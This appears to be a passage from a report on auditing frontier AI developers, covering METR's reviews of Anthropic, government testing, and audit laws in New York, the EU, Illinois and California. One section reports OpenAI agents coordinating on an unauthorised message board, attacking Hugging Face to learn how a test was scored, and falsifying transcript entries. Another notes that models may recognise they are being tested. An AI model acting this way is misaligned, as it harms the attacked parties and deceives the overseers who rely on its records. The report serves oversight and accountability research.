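Developers have had more outside examination since then, but not obviously at a higher assurance level. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two rounds of risk assessment exercises in 2026, as well as tests of new models in partnership with Anthropic and OpenAI. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that both companies are expanding their work with outside evaluators. The six companies that Stan describes have also promised to hire auditors. But the main engagements with published results are still much shorter or narrower than AAL-2 requires.

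### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. It defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic asked METR to examine the argument.

METR had about ten weeks to review Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received the full, unredacted report, a critique by one of Anthropic's internal teams, and samples of test data. METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that the company had not trained the models to hide a dangerous ability.

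The checklist exposed a mistake by Anthropic, which first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure matters because monitors read that reasoning for signs of trouble, and training can make it less reliable. Anthropic's staff already had the evidence but did not re-examine it until METR asked for details. They then found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and Anthropic revised its report.

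METR could not check Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into each model, and it could not publish the company's answers to the checklist. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but recorded three significant and nine minor disagreements, down from six significant and 17 minor in an earlier draft.

This review meets the definition of an audit, though only modestly. METR is independent, and it gathered evidence and published a conclusion. It used Anthropic's own claims as its criteria and judged whether the information was adequate, whether the reasoning was rigorous and whether it agreed with the claims. The weakest part is the claim of "very low" risk, because nobody quantified it and another auditor could reasonably set a different threshold. METR also relied on earlier tests of the models' abilities instead of running new ones for the review.

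A second review, of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, took about three weeks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agrees with Anthropic's overall conclusion but criticises some of the evidence. Anthropic had reported that none of 16 employees thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had first said this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after the company followed up with them. METR did not know how the company had done this and worried that it might have pressured them.

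METR also said it was confident partly because people had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That is sensible evidence, but no one has it when deciding whether to release a model.

Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of this review, but it let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so readers would at least have noticed if it never appeared. In future, METR wants Anthropic to have a right only to redact reviews. In May 2026, METR published a further review, which covered the risks of Anthropic's models automating research (METR, 2026). It released the original and an updated version, and recommended the original, which assesses Anthropic's argument as METR first received it.

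### Government testing before release

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some frontier models before release. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes a case in which both examined the cyber, biological and chemical capabilities of a developer's model, as well as its safeguards. The UK institute also tried to break through the safeguards.

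These tests can go deeper than those an ordinary customer could run. Brundage and colleagues report that some developers have given government testers internal documents and the models' written reasoning. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, the British institute asked developers for regular technical discussions, details of planned safeguards and the results of internal tests. It also asked for enough time to check its results and report back before a release.

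*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that external evaluators often have limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. A tester with three days may find nothing only because it ran out of time, so a report should include how long the testers had.

Government testing is usually an evaluation rather than an audit. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the purpose of this testing as informing governments by measuring capabilities that may pose risks. Testers can do this without setting a pass mark or deciding whether the developer has met one.

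The American case is harder to classify because the government has kept its framework for evaluating frontier models secret. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the campaign group Protect Democracy obtained 132 pages of records after a legal challenge, but that almost nobody knows what the framework contains. If officials apply fixed criteria and rely on the result, their testing could be an audit for the government's own use. A hospital choosing a model cannot treat the testing as an audit, because it does not know what criteria the model had to meet.

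### The Hugging Face investigation

After the break-in, OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI's test was scored.

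The investigators had unusually good access to records of what the agents did. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files, and time with nine of its researchers. For the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI chose by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out this limitation, OpenAI supplied a much broader set.

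The investigators then tested whether the broader set was complete. They picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the actions that had produced them. They estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. A financial auditor might test a company's list of sales in a similar way, by checking that each delivery note has a matching sale on the list.

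The evidence had other weaknesses. The investigators could not query the internal model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. The agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, although the cases the investigators found were small and obvious. The three investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. Some of the agents on the message board had run on the same model, and METR could not rule out that it had misrepresented some of the evidence.

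OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered which models took part, what the agents did and how they reasoned. They did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the security breach went, or whether the company's planned repairs would work. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI published a 37-page report on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report. The investigators had not checked OpenAI's report, because they had not seen it before publication.

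OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except the broad terms of the engagement. The investigators could say whether a cut had affected their conclusions, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important except where they noted otherwise. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. METR stood by its conclusions but admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions.

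This was an independent investigation based on evidence, but not an audit. The investigators had no standard to judge OpenAI against, and they reached no conclusion about whether the company had met its obligations. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the powers of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. Such powers would let investigators examine the safeguards and repairs that OpenAI left out. However, they would probably require a new law, and METR published its findings within seven weeks of the attack without them.

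### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

The Belfer Center's review of evaluation reports, by Casper and three co-authors, is the broadest attempt to answer this question. They narrowed 1,120 separate findings to 211 adverse ones, each of which came from tests of an identifiable model or developer and described a possible hazard under frontier developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk, and 154 of those had no adequate public response.

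A response counted as adequate only if it was a specific and proportionate measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to document it publicly and credit the finding. This test is demanding because it excludes fixes that companies made without disclosing them. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57 per cent, but the study's result would be the same.

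The study is therefore much better evidence about accountability than about safety. The researchers also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

METR's work with Anthropic is a more encouraging example, since Anthropic revised its risk reports in response to criticism. But many of the revisions improved an argument without making a model safer. METR also recommended practical changes, such as monitoring nearly all of the staff's use of Anthropic's coding tool instead of 10 per cent. A later auditor could check whether Anthropic had made these changes.

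Casper et al. compare AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that formal rules on access, responses, repairs and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. At present, an evaluator who publishes a serious finding may have no right to ask what the company did about it.

### Can auditors keep pace?

Outside examiners still do a minority of the evaluations. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. Developers carried out 68 per cent of these evaluations internally, and the same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly. The count covers only what developers disclosed, so it may miss confidential work.

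Adding auditors is difficult because they need varied skills. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team should match the development team role for role, since otherwise nobody can audit the work done in the missing roles. If he is right, a team of three cannot audit a frontier developer, however capable its members. An auditor can save time by using AI to read the evidence, as METR did, but then has to check the AI's work. METR's AI agents made mistakes that METR found a reasonable human researcher would mostly have avoided, and some went unnoticed for a while.

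Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside companies would give the evaluators more time and better access to staff. But Chiodo fears that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators would reduce this risk, though each new team would have to learn how the company works.

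They also disagree with Amodei about redactions. Under his proposal, Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards replied that companies would make these decisions for political and commercial reasons. The Hugging Face investigators' statement about redactions partly addresses this objection, because readers can learn from it whether the auditor thinks something important is missing.

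More access does not always produce better evidence, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out. METR warned in its review of the Opus 4.6 report that models may recognise that they are being tested. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in ordinary use.

### Staff who can speak freely

An auditor often depends on employees to explain what the documents leave out. In its first review of Anthropic, METR wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing staff who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published the review. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's answers.

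One interview is very weak evidence that nobody would disagree. If 10 per cent of the relevant staff knew of a serious error, an interview with one randomly chosen employee would have a 90 per cent chance of missing it. METR would need 29 such interviews to bring that chance below 5 per cent, even if everyone spoke honestly. Volunteers may also differ from their colleagues, and people who fear for their jobs may not volunteer. METR separately asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic said it had received no reports that it was breaking its safety policy on sabotage risks, but that is reassuring only if staff felt able to complain.

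If a developer dismisses a researcher who has been talking to its auditor, the company may say the researcher broke its confidentiality rules, while the researcher says the real reason was an unwelcome warning about safety. Outsiders may be unable to tell who is right. The dismissal may be justified, since companies have good reason to protect confidential information and an employee can break a reasonable rule while talking to an auditor. But other employees may still become more cautious with auditors if they are unsure what they may say. A company can reduce that uncertainty by agreeing in writing, before an audit starts, what staff may share and through which channels. Brundage and colleagues also want protected ways for employees to report concerns, with rewards for whistleblowers at the highest level of assurance.

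## What happens when a law or government agreement calls for an audit?

Frontier developers have mostly been able to choose whether outsiders examine them. In 2023, audits became mandatory for employers in New York City and large online platforms in the European Union. The platforms publish long audit reports every year, but few of the employers seem to have published anything. These two laws give some idea of what to expect from the audit measures that several American governments passed or proposed in 2026.

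### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, which New York City passed in 2021 and has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that help employers choose people for jobs or promotions. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

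The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The combinations can reveal bias that doesn't appear in the separate figures. Suppose 100 people from each group apply, and the tool selects 30 white women, 30 black men, 10 white men and 10 black women. It has selected 20 per cent of women, men, black applicants and white applicants, but only a third as many black women as white women.

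The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking other laws. The audit also doesn't cover age or disability.

Under the city's rules, an auditor is not independent if it helped use, develop or distribute the tool. It also can't have a job with the employer or the vendor during the audit, or a financial interest in either. The audit fee doesn't count as a financial interest, so the company can still choose and pay its auditor.

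The definition of a covered tool is the law's weakest part. The tool must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which the city's rules limit to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other evidence. An employer whose recruiters treat a résumé score as one of five equally important factors is therefore outside the law, even if in practice they never call anyone with a low score. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, and they don't have to tell anyone what they decided.

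### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents as a job applicant would. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

Fewer than 5 per cent of the employers had posted an audit, but this is not a compliance rate. Some of the other 373 employers had probably broken the law, some used no automated tool, and some had decided that their tool fell outside the definition. Because an outsider cannot tell these groups apart, the absence of a report does not show whether an employer complied, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

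Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. That could mean most hiring tools are reasonably fair to the groups the law covers, but employers with bad results also had more reason to decide the law didn't apply to them. Suppose 200 employers commission audits and half get a ratio below 0.8. If 18 per cent of those with good results publish them and 1 per cent of those with bad results do, the public sees 18 good reports and one bad one.

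The city's enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department responsible for the law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in about two years. The number of complaints is a poor measure of how many problems existed, because three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department, and applicants may not know that a tool rejected them.

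An employer can owe up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts separately, so a year of daily use could cost about $546,500. If an audit cost $20,000 (an invented figure), an employer concerned only with money would expect to save by ignoring the law whenever its chance of paying the full fine was below about 3.7 per cent. The city found one violation in two years, so many employers could reasonably have guessed that their chance was lower.

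### Europe's platform audits

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company has much less room to decide that it isn't covered, because the European Commission designates the online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and publishes the list. Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor examines whether the service has met its obligations on matters such as illegal content, advertising, the protection of children, and risks to society from its algorithms.

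The auditor must reach its conclusions with reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels accountants use. The platform has to provide data, open its premises and answer questions. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor also may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

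Most of the first reports appeared in late 2024. EY audited the platforms of Meta and Google, KPMG audited TikTok, FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. Typically, the auditor found that the platform had met most of its obligations and failed some. Under the Commission's rules, a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so the conclusions on each obligation are more informative than the overall opinion.

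A platform with a poor result has a month to say how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. It must publish the audit and this response within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential material from the public version, but the Commission gets the full version. The Belfer Center's researchers found that a similar process is missing for frontier models, where companies often give no public answer to the serious findings evaluators publish.

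The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly over X's advertising records and the access it gave researchers. The audits did not lead to this fine, because the Commission had published its preliminary findings in July 2024, months before X's first audit report came out. The audits have clearly produced documents, but it is harder to tell how much they have changed what the platforms do, especially since most of the requirements concerned procedures and the auditors often had to use the platforms' own benchmarks.

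### External evaluation under the EU's AI code

The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, those that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Developers that sign this chapter commit to testing these models themselves and to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them.

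The commitment has two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a similar model that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint any. The second exception is understandable in a field with so few evaluators, but it gives a reluctant developer some reason to set terms that good evaluators would refuse.

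The code requires an evaluation, but this might not produce a verdict on whether the developer met a standard, and the developer sets the level of risk it will accept. The developer sends its report to the Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the Act, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can't fine a company merely for refusing to sign the code.

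### Illinois requires a yearly audit

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that California and New York already had transparency and safety laws for these companies but did not require audits. The governor signed the Illinois bill, SB 315, on 6 July, though *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) gives the date as 7 July. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

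The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some developers to hire an auditor every year. The requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

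The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, the most important of which is to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer tests for catastrophic risk, protects its models' weights and manages models that only its own staff use. Including internal models is a real strength, given that an internal model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. But the Act covers only catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents of certain kinds that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An auditor could therefore find a company fully compliant even if its chatbot encourages emotional dependence.

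The Act specifies which topics a developer's framework must cover but mostly leaves the commitments to the developer. One developer might promise to test every model for hacking ability before any employee uses it, while another promises to test "where appropriate". If both skip a test, only the first has clearly broken its framework. The audit therefore gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. Publication limits this somewhat, since anyone can compare the frameworks, and a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish a justification within 30 days.

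Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase familiar in accounting but hard to apply to AI models. They must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with frontier safety experts. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. Unlike the European rules, the audit provisions don't mention auditors consulting for the same client or require a change of auditor after some years.

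The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The Act does not expressly give the auditor a right to run tests on a model or interview staff. The developer may require the auditor to read the materials on its own premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions are sensible for the details of a bioweapons test, but they could make it hard to compare thousands of records.

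The report must say whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer must also describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get the redacted copy, and the Act lets the developer keep the redactions even when these offices ask for access. Illinois officials may therefore know less about what auditors found than the European Commission does.

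According to Latham & Watkins, only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An earlier version of the bill published by the Illinois General Assembly applied these penalties both to developers that failed to have an audit and to those that broke their own frameworks. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue, while the maximum fine under Europe's platform law would be $30 million. One million dollars is also roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimated a single audit at the second of their four assurance levels would cost. A company that considered only the first fine would have little reason to buy a thorough audit, though being known for breaking the law could cost it far more.

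### California regulates the auditors

California passed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires an AI company to be audited. The governor approved the first, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, on 9 September. This law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". The agency must consider an applicant's expertise, conflicts of interest and independence, and decide when to suspend or remove an organisation. It must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

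SB 813 explicitly does not require anyone to hire one of these organisations in order to develop or sell AI. A company that gets an audit gains some help in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is a modest incentive, because a careful company would probably try to use a good audit as evidence even without the rule. The rule is also safer for the public than letting an audit block a lawsuit, because the company chooses and pays the auditor.

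The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. According to the official digest, reproduced by CalMatters, the agency has until 1 January 2029 to set it up. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering. The public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors. CIO Dive adds that the registry comes with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

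Registration could make it harder for a bad auditor to keep finding clients. But buyers may take a registration number as proof of quality, and small specialist groups may leave the market because of the fees and paperwork. A company could also avoid the rules by commissioning work that doesn't meet the definition of a covered audit. SB 813 defines one as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law, which would exclude a good deal of model testing.

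Virginia has gone less far. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study licensing AI auditors and recommend a bill, which legislators might consider in early 2027. The Coalition is an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on several of these measures, so it has an incentive to be optimistic.

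None of these state laws will require a frontier developer to have an audit before 2028, and California's registry may not open until a year after the first Illinois audits begin. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit", which may be right for new bills.

### Bills in Congress

Three federal bills would go much further than any state law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of them.

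The bills differ most in who does the examining. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act both rely on independent verification organisations. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, uses them.

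Blocking a release would be a much stronger sanction than the fines in Illinois. A developer that expects to earn $100 million a week from a new model would lose $1 million in less than two hours of delay. The power to block releases would put more pressure on evaluators, because a private firm whose report could delay a launch would have a lot to lose by upsetting its client. Government evaluators would avoid that conflict, but the government would have to recruit them from the same small pool of experts. Most of SAFE's measures would also not take effect for 18 months.

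### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The December commitments list SpaceX in place of xAI.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four commitments. Each company must monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and make sure the models do not hack other systems. An internal team, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee oversee these controls. The external auditor or evaluator must assess whether the controls "are operating as intended".

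The words "as intended" matter because the company decides what it intends. An auditor could confirm that a monitoring system reads 10 per cent of an AI agent's actions, as planned, without asking whether 10 per cent is enough. In accounting terms, the accord calls for a check on whether a control operates, but not clearly for a check on whether its design is adequate. A conscientious auditor would look at both, but a company could limit the contract to the first and still keep its promise.

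The signatories agreed on dates in December, after meeting the administration's AI task force. The table is based on Stan's list.

| By | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | To appoint an outside auditor, set up its own safety-monitoring team, and publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | To adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and to try to convene the board committee for a compliance review |

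Auditors have no deadline for starting or finishing. They could also be in place a month before the standards they will presumably use. That could help if they get to criticise drafts, although they would then be judging standards they had helped to write.

The accord is voluntary, though Mascellino reports that Trump called it "morally binding". It doesn't define independence, so Desai thinks two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formalising self-regulation and reports that Amodei called it only "a start". The accord could still achieve something, because the companies made their promises in public, journalists can ask on 1 January whether each has hired an auditor, and the text leaves room for future laws.

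### Why some mandates produce reports

The table compares the measures already in place. "Access" means what the auditor has a right to see, though a company may let the auditor see more.

| Measure | Trigger | Criteria | Access | Publication | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Using a tool that carries decisive weight in hiring or promotion | Set bias calculations, with no pass mark | No specific right | Summary of results before use | Up to $1,500 per violation, counted daily |
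| EU Digital Services Act | Designation by the Commission | Legal duties, often measured by the platform's benchmarks | Data, premises and answers to questions | Audit and company's response within three months | Up to 6% of turnover |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Signing the code and offering a model with systemic risk | Risk levels that the developer sets | Enough to evaluate the model | Report to the AI Office, sometimes with a public summary | None for leaving the code, but fines under the AI Act |
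| Illinois SB 315 | Computing power and revenue | The Act and the developer's own framework | Materials reasonably necessary, with security limits | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None for AI companies | Standards for auditors, due by 2028 | No specific right | Yearly reports by designated auditors on their methods | Auditors can lose their designation, and unregistered ones may not work from 2029 |
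| White House accord | Signing the accord | The company's own controls | Not specified | Reports to the board committee | None |

What triggers the audit requirement probably explains most of the difference between New York and Europe. The Commission's list of designated platforms is public, so a missing audit would be obvious within months. In New York, the requirement depends on whether an employer's recruiters give a score more weight than an interview, which outsiders can't see. A regulator there has to prove that the law applies before it can ask for the report. The large European fines surely help, but they would do little if each platform could decide privately that it wasn't large enough to need an audit.

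Illinois is closer to Europe on this point. Outsiders can't easily check how much computing power a company used, but few companies train models at the scale the Act covers, and most are well known. From January 2027, large frontier developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement with the state. The Act should therefore produce a report from nearly every company it covers, even though its fines are small.

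How informative the audit reports will be depends largely on the audit criteria and the auditor's access. New York's law is better than most in this respect because it specifies calculations precisely enough that two auditors with the same data should get nearly the same answer, and readers can compare employers. Reports in Illinois will probably be longer and harder to compare, because each developer writes much of its own test. The accord could produce anything from a short letter to the board to a deep investigation, and the public may never see the result.

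Where these measures lead to an audit, the company being audited still chooses the auditor and normally pays for the work, the same arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. Of these measures, only the SAFE draft would clearly give the audit to someone the company doesn't choose.

New York could fix the worst problem with its law without changing the audit. It could require every employer above a certain size to state each year whether it uses software to score or rank candidates. An employer that believes its software falls outside the law would have to explain why. Employers could still lie, but they would have to do so in writing. The city would then know which employers were required to have an audit, and researchers could count how many had failed to publish one.
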